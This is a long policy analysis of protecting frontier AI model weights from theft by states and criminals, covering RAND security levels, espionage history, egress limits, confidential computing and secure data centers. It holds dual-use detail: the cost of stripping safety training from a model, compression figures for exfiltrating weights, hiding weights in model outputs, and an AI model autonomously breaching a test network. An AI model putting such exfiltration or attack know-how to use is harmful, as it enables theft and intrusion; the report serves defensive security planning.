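Some of the rules help whether or not a company passes its assessment. The 72-hour reporting rule lets the government warn other contractors about an attack. Requiring contractors to keep logs helps investigators work out what an intruder took, which Microsoft could not do when it tried to explain the theft of its signing key. These measures probably help against most attackers, though nobody has shown that they stop the best ones.

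### Where the rules sit on RAND's scale

RAND includes NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 among its measures for SL3, the security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state requires SL5.

The 24 extra requirements at CMMC Level 3 are meant for advanced persistent threats, the government's term for skilled and patient intruders who often work for states, but state hackers vary a great deal. A group that relies on stolen passwords and deceptive emails might fail against a company that meets all 134 requirements. An operation with a hundred specialists and a year to prepare, which RAND expects at the next of its security levels, could look for unknown software flaws, recruit an employee and tamper with equipment before delivery.

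Following the two standards is not enough for a contractor to reach SL3, because RAND calls for other measures too. Almost all the certificates issued so far are for CMMC Level 2, and the suspension came before the Pentagon began requiring Level 3.

The contractor rules also may not cover an AI lab's own models, because they protect only the government's information. The definition of controlled unclassified information excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not create or receive for the government. A lab could therefore win a Pentagon contract, get the network it uses for that contract certified, and leave the weights of its commercial models outside the assessment.

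Even if a lab voluntarily applied the rules to its weights, they would leave gaps. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-171, with how labs train large models. It found that many of the protections still apply, but the standards were written for ordinary offices and data centers. For instance, they assume that security equipment can inspect traffic between parts of a network. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange data too fast to be inspected this way, and the connections between them often have no place to install the equipment.

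The standards also do too little to protect checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that point, so a thief who reaches the backup storage can steal them without breaking into the training cluster. The foundation recommends starting with a stricter NIST catalog, SP 800-53, and adding rules for checkpoints, the connections between chips, and the systems that manage the machines.

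## Deciding how much protection a lab needs

The Pentagon decides how much protection a contractor needs based on how its information is labeled. An AI lab that writes its own rules can start with what a thief would gain and who is likely to attempt the theft. The answer may differ between labs and between models at the same lab.

### The case that a theft would give a great deal

A thief who runs stolen weights on private computers escapes the lab's filters and monitoring, and can undo the training that makes the model refuse some requests. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research and once worked on security at Anthropic, said in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. A much larger model would cost more to retrain, but a state could easily afford it.

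Protecting a model's weights matters most when the lab deliberately withholds some of the model's abilities. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses the fewest hacking requests only to approved security specialists, and it monitors their use. Someone with the weights could make a version at least as permissive and use it unmonitored.

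Ladish also expects thieves to be less careful than the labs they steal from. A government that takes a model because it fears losing a race is unlikely to spend months testing it for dangerous behavior, or to keep it away from weapons research.

Stolen insights take longer to become useful, but they can greatly reduce the computing power a thief needs. At the pace of progress between 2012 and 2023, a thief who gained a year's worth of advances in technique could get the same result with about a third of the computing power.

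A lab may also undervalue its own secrets, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, makes this argument in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo adds that a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. A board that compares the cost of protection only with the lab's own likely losses will therefore choose too low a level.

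### The case that it would give less

Running one copy of a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 takes dozens of chips, and a government that wanted to offer such a model to a whole army or economy would need many thousands. If chips are scarce, running the stolen model leaves fewer for training the country's own.

Models also age quickly, and a would-be thief can get much of their value legally. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Distillation may help keep that gap small. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, so the gap is larger than average in some of the abilities that worry governments most.

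These figures give a rough estimate of how long a thief's advantage lasts. Suppose a state steals a model three months before its release and takes one month to get it running. If free models are three months behind the released ones, the state has about five months before anyone can download something as good. The same calculation gives eight or nine months for hacking.

Five months is not long, but the estimate assumes a single theft. An intruder who stays inside the lab for a year, about the average for APT1's intrusions, can keep up with the lab by taking each new model as it appears.

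A stolen model loses only some of its value as it ages. A two-year-old model is little use to a company that wants to compete with the lab, but if it can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models appear. The danger from the theft shrinks only when defenses improve, or when a freely available model offers the same help and the theft therefore adds little. A lab needs to assess separately how much a stolen model would help a competitor and how much harm it could enable.

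### What earlier thefts were worth

The best-known argument that stolen technology is hard to use comes from weapons history. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier already has suitable laboratories, factories and skilled people (which they call absorptive capacity) and the inventor's know-how spreads easily.

Both conditions held before the First World War. Japan bought foreign warships, tested and improved on them, and by 1913 had two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts. Germany copied British battleships about as quickly.

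Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Building one takes a lot of tacit knowledge, which engineers learn through experience and cannot fully write down. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. Someone who steals the blueprint may learn the right depth for the screws, but still needs workers who can achieve it every time.

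The Soviet Union ran into this problem with submarine propellers. With help from the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, it learned how the United States made very quiet propellers, but its own milling machines were not precise enough to produce them. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary illegally sold it machines that were precise enough. Missing equipment can delay a thief for years, but sometimes the thief can buy it. A lack of chips could similarly delay a thief who has stolen AI research, so export controls on chips are part of a lab's protection.

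Gilli and Gilli's main modern example is China, which has struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive cyberespionage. Ladish draws nearly the opposite lesson from the F-35, because its designs cost more than $50 billion to develop and helped China build a similar-looking aircraft. The two readings are compatible, since a copier can save years and still not catch up. *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbed foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced systems as a limit. That technology presumably includes legal purchases as well as stolen designs, so the share due to spying is unknown.

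The best estimate of how much industrial espionage helps the country doing it comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used records of the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. It matched the reports to industries and examined whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in industries that received more information. It measured total factor productivity, the output not explained by the amounts of labor and capital, which roughly captures technology and efficiency.

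They estimated that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the East's productivity was actually 30 percent of the West's, for example, it would have been about 26 percent without espionage. Two decades of successful spying therefore helped noticeably, but most of the gap remained.

The exact figure is uncertain. A 2017 draft put it at 10.3 percent, according to ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that the results were similar when the economists used output per worker instead. A harder problem is that a government may spy most for the industries it also helps in other ways, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effects of spying from the effects of that help.

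Two of the study's other findings matter more for AI labs. A few high-quality items produced most of the gain, so a lab could lose most of what matters in a small theft. The gain was also especially large in industries already close to the West German frontier, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity. This is worrying for AI labs because the companies most likely to receive stolen research are only months behind and have skilled staff ready to use it.

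The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much time espionage can save a scientifically strong country in a hurry. In 1951 a US congressional committee concluded that spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It tested a close copy of the American design in August 1949, so espionage probably saved two or three years at most. Even with this intelligence, Soviet scientists still had to find uranium and build reactors.

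These estimates are informed guesses, because nobody can know how the program would have gone without the spies. But even a year or two's head start can be decisive when a weapon is new. If AI models keep improving as quickly as they have in 2026, a similar head start would span several generations of models.

### Where weights differ from an aircraft design

A thief who steals an aircraft design still needs factories and experience to build the aircraft, but stolen model weights are already the finished product. Much of the skill that went into training is built into the weights, so the thief can use the model without understanding how it was trained. With enough chips, the architecture and competent engineers, the thief can have the model working within weeks and then run as many copies as the chips allow, whereas stealing an actual F-22 would yield only one aircraft.

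The Gillis' first condition is therefore easy to meet for weights. Their second condition, that know-how must spread, hardly applies until the thief wants to build a successor model.

Algorithmic insights are much more like the aircraft design than weights are, especially when they form a long training pipeline full of choices that only the original team can explain. A thief who takes such a pipeline will repeat many of the lab's mistakes. The history of weapons copying is therefore a reasonable guide to stolen research, but it understates the danger of stolen weights.

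It also suggests how the two thefts might combine. The stolen weights would immediately give the thief a strong model, which could help interpret the stolen code and experiment logs. No public case shows how much this would help, but it would weaken the protection that tacit knowledge has provided.

### Which attackers to plan for

The contractor and technology cases leave little doubt that states will try to break into a frontier lab, but it is harder to judge how much effort they will make. Ladish suggests that SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading cyber powers, might be enough for a lab ranked 400th on China's list of targets, but he expects the leading AI companies to rank much higher. A lab can't see the list, so it has to infer its rank from what it has that a state would want to steal.

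Attacks are also becoming cheaper. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model had to find its way through the network without human help. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute had not planted a weakness for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

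| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the AI Security Institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. The first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

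Thesis9 lists the main conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automated controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started roughly where an intruder would be after a first break-in, though without any passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access, and the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

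The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test is a good guide to what a thief could do with the weights, though not to what an ordinary customer can do. An attacker who stole the weights of such a model would have a tool for breaking into other companies, including other labs.

RAND's lowest class of attacker, the amateur, has up to $1,000 for an operation, enough for nearly six median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The $10 million budget of a standard state operation would pay for about 60,000. Neither attacker could simply buy these runs, because OpenAI restricts this use, and a real lab would be harder to attack than Zero Energy. Still, it has become much cheaper to search a network for weaknesses, work that RAND's 2024 classes measure in skilled people and months.

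*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, gives more reason for caution about the results. On Irregular's own challenges, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every task in finding and exploiting flaws. On challenges that tested avoiding detection, it succeeded only 52 percent of the time, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. Alert defenders may therefore give a lab an advantage that the Zero Energy network and many ordinary companies do not have. However, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at avoiding detection, and a state could supply the experience that the model lacks.

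Evidence from real attacks is less complete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' findings that state-associated groups already use AI in cyber operations. In September, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Nobody had then seen attacks increase as fast as the number of security fixes from software makers. By late November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop.

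In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI mainly to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers' operations. It does not think their aims have changed. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the growing risk on old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit in far greater numbers (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, 2026). A lab that has put off fixing old software now has less time to fix it than before.

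AI narrows the gap between criminals and states mostly in network attacks, because it does not yet recruit insiders or carry recording devices into meeting rooms. But RAND drew up its lists of protective measures in 2024, before any model could do what GPT-6.2 Astra did. A lab with every SL3 measure in place therefore cannot assume that it would stop the crime syndicates of late 2026. It has to test its defenses against attackers equipped with current models, and may need some SL4 measures to get the protection that SL3 was meant to provide.

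### SL3 now, with later steps tied to capability

One approach is to reach SL3 quickly and add protection as models become more dangerous. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, who are already a threat, and other companies have tested most of its methods. Stricter isolation would slow research, and falling behind may hurt a lab more than a theft would. If a free model will match the lab's best one within a few months, the extra protection does little good.

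Labs that follow this approach write down which model abilities will trigger which security level, but the level they choose can be too low. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version Nevo examined, assigned only SL2, which is not meant to stop organized criminals, to models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass deaths.

A bigger difficulty is how long the next level takes to build. Ladish cites a RAND estimate that the research needed for SL5 could take up to five years. The AI Security Institute saw models progress from attacking a weakly defended network to attacking a hardened one in about seven months. If a lab waits until a model passes the threshold to start building, the protection could be ready years too late.

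GPT-6.2 Astra has already crossed one threshold for hacking. OpenAI rated it "Critical" in November 2026, and the UK institute's results support that rating. OpenAI defines "Critical", its highest cyber rating, partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Anyone who favored waiting for dangerous abilities can hardly use that argument to delay protecting this model.

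### A sprint toward SL5

Nevo proposes that the US government immediately start a two-to-three-year program to develop the tools for SL5, the highest security level. These include tamper-resistant hardware, more secure software, better staff screening and a secure data center. Labs would not have to use them all at once. The program is meant to let the country raise its protection quickly if a model turns out to be strategically important, and Nevo argues that having this option does not slow AI development.

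For the data center, for example, the government would first build small prototypes that can run models but not train them. The prototypes would also provide emergency protection for a model found to be dangerous only after training. If they worked, the government would build full-scale centers, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars.

An emergency shelter can't protect a model that was already stolen during training. Labs also may not use the tools once they are built, since their reasons for delay will remain. A government that pays for the option would be wise to decide in advance who can order a lab to use it, and on what evidence.

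Even so, the proposal deals with the main weakness of waiting, which is that research on hardware and construction takes years. In its early stages, this research costs little compared with training frontier models, and it does not disrupt a lab's daily work. Isolating researchers from their tools is disruptive, but a lab can postpone that until a model justifies it.

The table shows one way to combine these arguments. The levels are judgments, since nobody has measured how much theft each one prevents at an AI lab.

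| What the lab holds | What a state would gain | Reasonable target |
|---|---|---|
| Models no better than free ones | Little from the weights, possibly more from research or customer data | SL3 for whatever is not already public |
| Models a few months ahead of free ones | Several months of unmonitored use | SL3 now, SL4 under construction |
| A model with dangerous abilities that no free model has | A weapon or hacking tool without safeguards | SL4 for that model as soon as possible, and work on SL5 |
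| Models that greatly speed up AI research | A faster research program of its own | SL5 for both weights and insights |

A lab can belong in more than one row. It may protect its newest model at a higher level than its older ones, which limits how many people have to follow the strictest rules.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

Security specialists disagree about whether the last row of the table is realistic. On one online forum, an advocate of SL5 defined success as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. A critic with experience of highly secure systems replied that no known measure could achieve this for a file in daily use, other than not creating the file at all.

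The critic thought that RAND had left out several standard spying techniques, and that no lab would accept the isolation and supply-chain rules it did include. He had often told organizations what a given level of security required, and then seen them choose something weaker and treat it as equivalent. The advocate narrowed the disagreement, but did not end it, by clarifying that he meant one of China's three highest-priority cyber operations in a year, not one of the state's three most important goals.

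Neither side has test results to cite, because no organization has tested SL5 protection of a frontier model against a real top-priority operation. RAND's experts were similarly divided. The critic's point about substitutes is the best supported, since defense contractors reported scores far above what outside assessors found. The evidence is too weak to support either his claim that success is impossible or a confident figure of 80 or 90 percent.

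The dispute matters less for planning than it seems to, because even the advocate's optimistic estimate leaves a substantial chance of theft. If a lab has an 80 to 90 percent chance of staying safe over two years and the risk stays constant, it has a 23 to 43 percent chance of a theft within five years. If three labs hold similar models, each with that level of protection and independent risks, the chance that at least one has its weights stolen within two years is 27 to 49 percent.

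### Planning for a theft that succeeds

The critic in the forum would rather prepare for the consequences of theft than rely on preventing it. He doubted that labs would do so, because they would first have to admit that their defenses would probably fail. Planning for theft is more useful as an addition to strong security than as a replacement. Security that only delays theft is still valuable when models become outdated within months, since a lab that holds off a thief for half a year may deny a competitor most of the benefit.

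A thief can easily remove safeguards added at the end of training, so a lab may be better off leaving the most dangerous material, such as detailed work on pathogens, out of the training data. It can also keep fewer copies of its most capable models and delete those it no longer uses.

A lab can also prepare by protecting the people a stolen model might harm. If a model is good at finding software flaws, the lab can let the makers of widely used software run it first and fix what it finds. The model would then be less useful to a thief. This works only if the makers act quickly and their customers install the fixes.

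The lab and its government also need to agree on what to do if they suspect a theft. They may have to warn other companies, change passwords and keys that the thief could have taken, and decide whether to train or release the next model before they have found the intruder. An intruder who is still inside could steal each new model too, so finishing the next one sooner could make the loss worse.

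## Protecting the model weights

Once a lab has chosen a security level, it can start with measures other companies already use and work up to ones that need new buildings and chips. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, but a lab in a hurry should start early on anything that takes years. The later measures depend on the earlier ones, since a vault for the weights does little good if a researcher has another copy on a laptop.

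Researchers at some frontier labs still sometimes kept weights on their own machines in May 2025, according to a talk that month by Lisa Thiergart (2025), *Security*. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to make the highest security level available to labs, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. These were informal estimates, and labs may have improved since.

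### SL3: fewer copies and narrower access

At SL3, a lab keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else. It might have one copy for training, one for research and one for serving customers. Each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and RAND recommends that no more than 20 people have the technical ability to make one. This blocks an intruder who looks for a neglected copy instead of attacking a guarded one. Russian hackers took a similar approach when they entered Microsoft through an old test account.

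The lab then stops even authorized staff from reading the weights directly. They work through an interface, a program that performs a few permitted operations and returns only the results. Customers send text and receive text. Researchers who train the model further can feed in data and corrections without seeing the weights. For experiments that need more freedom, RAND suggests a server where researchers can run any code but can take out only a little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. Anyone who needs unrestricted access works in a room that has no network connection and that no electronic devices enter or leave.

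With these interfaces in place, an intruder who steals a researcher's password can use the model but cannot download it. The closed room also protects against someone like Peter Williams, who carried code out of Trenchant on a portable drive. But the interfaces need careful design. If a function returns any one weight the user chooses, an intruder could copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. Much of the popular software for debugging and studying models gives users full access to the weights, so a lab would have to rewrite it or use it only in the closed room.

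RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's own figures for SL3 are 100 people for the limited-output server and 50 for the closed room.

At least two people must also approve any change to the code that controls access to the weights. This stops a single bribed engineer, or a hacker using one engineer's account, from secretly weakening those controls. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that a hacker who has taken over two employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

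Finally, SL3 calls for two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if either fails, the lab treats the whole system as having failed. Two products that rely on the same login system are not independent, because anyone who steals its signing key, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft, gets past both. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

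### SL4: isolated storage and limits built into hardware

At SL4, a lab has to assume that attackers can defeat its software. It keeps the weights on a server, or in a data center, that is physically separate from everything else and has only a few defined connections to the outside. Technicians remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and seal the USB ports. The lab keeps phones and laptops away from the area, and even two people together cannot get in without a third person's approval. These steps block hackers trying to move across from the office network, and they make it harder for a visitor or employee to plant a device.

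Requests to the model pass through simple, specialized hardware that accepts only a few commands. Unlike an ordinary server, it does not let an intruder install a program. The activity logs leave through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a light sensor at the other, so no data can travel back. An intruder who controls the protected machines can therefore stop sending accurate logs but cannot erase the ones already sent.

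RAND also recommends a hardware egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected site. It suggests limiting the site's total yearly output to no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights, although it says the right figure needs more research. An intruder with an administrator's password can change a software limit but cannot make a slow cable carry more data. The cap also works against new attacks because it does not depend on recognizing them.

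### How long a theft would take

Copying the weights over a network takes 8S/(cR) seconds, where S is their size in bytes, c is the factor by which compression shrinks them, R is the connection's speed in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. Copying two terabytes at one megabit per second takes about 185 days, or less than 12 days if the thief first compresses the weights 16-fold.

Defenders therefore need to know how far a thief can compress a model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. Companies usually want a compressed model to run quickly and well, but a thief can accept more damage at first and repair the model with further training after the theft. The researchers compressed the models, retrained them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which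 guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits kept per weight, from 16 | Compression | Exam score, before and after | Time for 2 terabytes at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 56.5 → 55.5 | 23 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 56.5 → 54.9 | 13 days |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 56.5 → 48.4 | 7 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 70.5 → 65.5 | 35 days |
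| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 70.5 → 61.2 | 26 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 10.7-fold | 70.5 → 48.5 | 17 days |

The 1.15-bit version of the smaller model did best, losing only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The larger model lost far more, but the comparison is unfair because that model received only 50 million tokens (fragments of words) of repair training, against 1 billion for the smaller one. An exam like MMLU also may not detect damage to harder abilities, such as writing long programs.

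The study's headline range of 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" therefore goes beyond what the exams show. Its most alarming figure, 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, comes from measuring how closely the restored weights matched the originals, without full evaluations of that model. Still, larger models tended to compress better in the study's measurements, so a lab should not assume that 14-fold is the limit.

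How much compression shrinks the file also depends on the weights' starting format. Kimi K3's weights already use only about four bits each, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would shrink the file about 3.5-fold. RAND advises labs to assume four-bit weights when setting limits, and then add a large margin. It suggests treating the useful part of a model as at least ten times smaller than the file in memory, partly because a fraction of some models might be dangerous by itself.

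Under the 5 percent limit, a thief would need 20 years to send out an uncompressed copy of the weights, whatever the model's size. Compressing the weights 14-fold would cut that to about 17 months, but by then the model would be worth much less to a competitor. The thief would also have to compress them on the lab's own machines, and the lab might detect the theft from the extra computing.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group for research and storage, where little data needs to leave, but less strongly for a lab that sells access to its models.

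### Why serving customers is harder

Suppose a lab's model weights take up two terabytes and its customers receive a million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is four megabytes a second, or two terabytes in about six days. The lab cannot limit total outgoing data to less than its customers need, so even the lowest workable limit is high enough to let the whole model out.

The lab can divide the service among many separate sites or groups of machines and limit the output of each one. For a two-terabyte model, limiting yearly output to 5 percent of the model's size allows about 800 tokens a second, so serving a million tokens a second would require more than 1,200 protected groups. A thief who broke into one group would need years to copy the uncompressed model. But every group holds the same weights, so a thief who broke into all of them could copy a different piece from each.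 Using 1 percent of the total traffic, that thief would need about 19 months without compression and six weeks with 14-fold compression.

The kind of output matters at least as much. Brown and colleagues modeled a thief who hides weights in the model's answers to a large number of fake accounts. Under their assumptions, stealing a model of 1.8 trillion parameters would take about 188 days if the answers contain only text. One image per user per day cuts this to less than four days, and half an hour of video per user cuts it to minutes. They assume 32-fold compression and 200,000 accounts, so the times are closer to a worst case than a forecast. But a lab can respond to the difference between text and media by generating images and video on machines separate from those that hold the language model, and strictly limiting the connection between them.

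Labs can also reduce legitimate traffic, which lets them set a lower cap. For example, they can compress text before it leaves, or delete the model's intermediate reasoning when the customer only needs the answer.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. An intruder who controls the machine's operating system could then read them. Confidential computing decrypts and uses the weights inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator cannot see into. Before the weights arrive, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. The lab's key system releases the decryption key only if that code is on the approved list. Irregular explains that the model then runs on unencrypted weights that remain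 invisible from outside.

Many companies buy this technology to hide their own data from a cloud provider. A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats protecting the customer's data and protecting the model separately. For the weights, RAND adds conditions that an off-the-shelf product may not meet. The key must never leave the protected hardware, and the approved code must be able to output only the model's answers, because the hardware would also protect a program that leaks the weights.

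Nearly all of RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, but current chips do not fully protect the weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips control who can read their main memory but do not encrypt its contents. Someone who can physically probe the chip may therefore still recover the weights. Confidential computing also has to cover every machine involved, because a single unprotected server can expose the weights. Jain and colleagues report that most models still run without it, partly because it slows responses.

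Survey results from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC are more optimistic. According to VentureBeat, 18 percent of organizations already used confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it. But the survey covered organizations in general, and a bank's use of the technology to protect one database is little evidence of how an AI lab runs its largest models.

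### SL5: a network with no outside connection

One of the two ways to store weights under RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 is to keep them on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the network in any form, and several people must review the material first. The cap would not be enough by itself, because a two-terabyte model compressed 14-fold comes to 144 gigabytes, which could leave within three months. RAND therefore also limits each storage device that leaves to a hundredth of the size of the weights.

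The other way is to keep the weights in a new kind of hardware security module. Banks and governments already use these modules to hold secret keys. A module uses its key on request but never releases it, and it resists attempts to open it. A version for AI would hold the weights and return only the model's answers. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind, and in 2026 specialists still list it as something to develop.

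The most detailed plan for SL5 is the Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets out just over 40 controls based on NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. The Task Force's participants include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. This first draft deliberately covers only what takes years to prepare, mainly buildings, chips, suppliers and a vetted workforce. The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

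Under this standard, a lab's most sensitive work moves to a network with no connection to the outside world. This network contains smaller sections called weight enclaves, the only places where software can access the weights. Enclaves run only code that the lab has tested and signed, and nobody can write and run new code there interactively. Researchers, or AI models doing research, run their experiments in the rest of the isolated network, where the rules are looser. An intruder who takes over one of those experiments would still face a hardware limit on output at the edge of the enclave.

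Each enclave has to fit inside one building. People carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this makes it impractical to train a single model across several sites. Other links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

The buildings follow the rules for SCIFs, the secure rooms for sensitive intelligence. They have no windows except where safety codes require them, and their double-door entrances let only authorized people through. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronics give off, which spies can sometimes use to reconstruct data. These features are far easier to include in a new building than to add to a finished one.

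The Task Force wants the chips to stay protected even when an attacker controls the host computer. Each chip would control which memory the host can read, encrypt its links to other chips, reject unsigned code and detect tampering. On Nvidia's Blackwell, some of these protections depend on the host's main processor, and chipmakers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. Chips take years to design, so a lab that wants these features in 2029 has to discuss them with suppliers now.

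The standard is written mainly for a lab whose models do much of its AI research. Such a lab could earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by disconnecting the model. In 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a lab at SL5 could run models for users at all.

### Secure inference data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run models but do not train them. The design combines three older ideas from military and industrial systems: partitioning, data diodes and formal verification.

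Partitioning means dividing a system into parts that each hold only what they need. For example, the part that receives questions never has the weights, so breaking into it does not expose them. Diodes between the parts let data move only in the intended direction. One diode might carry questions in while a second, slower one carries answers out. The outgoing path still needs an egress limit, because a diode that lets answers out would also let out pieces of the weights.

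Formal verification addresses flaws in the parts that have to be trusted, such as the rules for passing data between partitions. Engineers write down precisely what a component must do and then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Such proofs are practical for small, simple components, which is one reason for leaving out every unnecessary feature. A proof cannot fix a mistaken specification or detect that someone altered the chip after the engineers finished it.

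Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar design choices by listing the steps a data center must perform and removing everything else. Their design has fixed software, no networking, very few people on site and strict limits on what physically enters. It is available only intermittently, and users face delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

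These choices rule out most commercial uses. A model with fixed software and little connectivity cannot search the web or work inside a customer's systems, and a broken machine may go unrepaired for a long time. RAND acknowledges these limits and recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now says organizations can build these centers with proven technology. The two statements are easier to reconcile because the new design gives up the internet connection and flexible software that made the problem so hard. The claim still needs testing, and RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping. The design could suit a dangerous model with a few approved users, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot with millions of users.

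### Tampered chips and equipment

All these measures depend on the hardware working as its maker says. A spy who alters a chip, a cable or a power unit before delivery may get around every software control. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Washington think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, calls this threat neglected and notes that AI data centers depend on some components made in China. It also warns about the management network, a second set of connections that technicians use to restart and repair machines remotely. A lab that limits only the main network may leave this one unprotected.

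Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for a spy to compromise everything at once. This is realistic for cables and encryption devices but less so for AI chips, since Jain and colleagues put Nvidia's share of that market at about 92 percent. Thiergart and colleagues therefore recommend that labs test a sample of chips before accepting them, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code and block the host from accessing protected memory. They also recommend physical inspections, including X-rays, for critical components.

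Sampling works better against widespread faults than against a targeted attack. If a spy altered 5 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the lab tested 1,000 at random, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of picking any of the altered ones, and it would still have to recognize the alteration. The lab therefore still needs independent layers of defense, ideally with different hardware in each.

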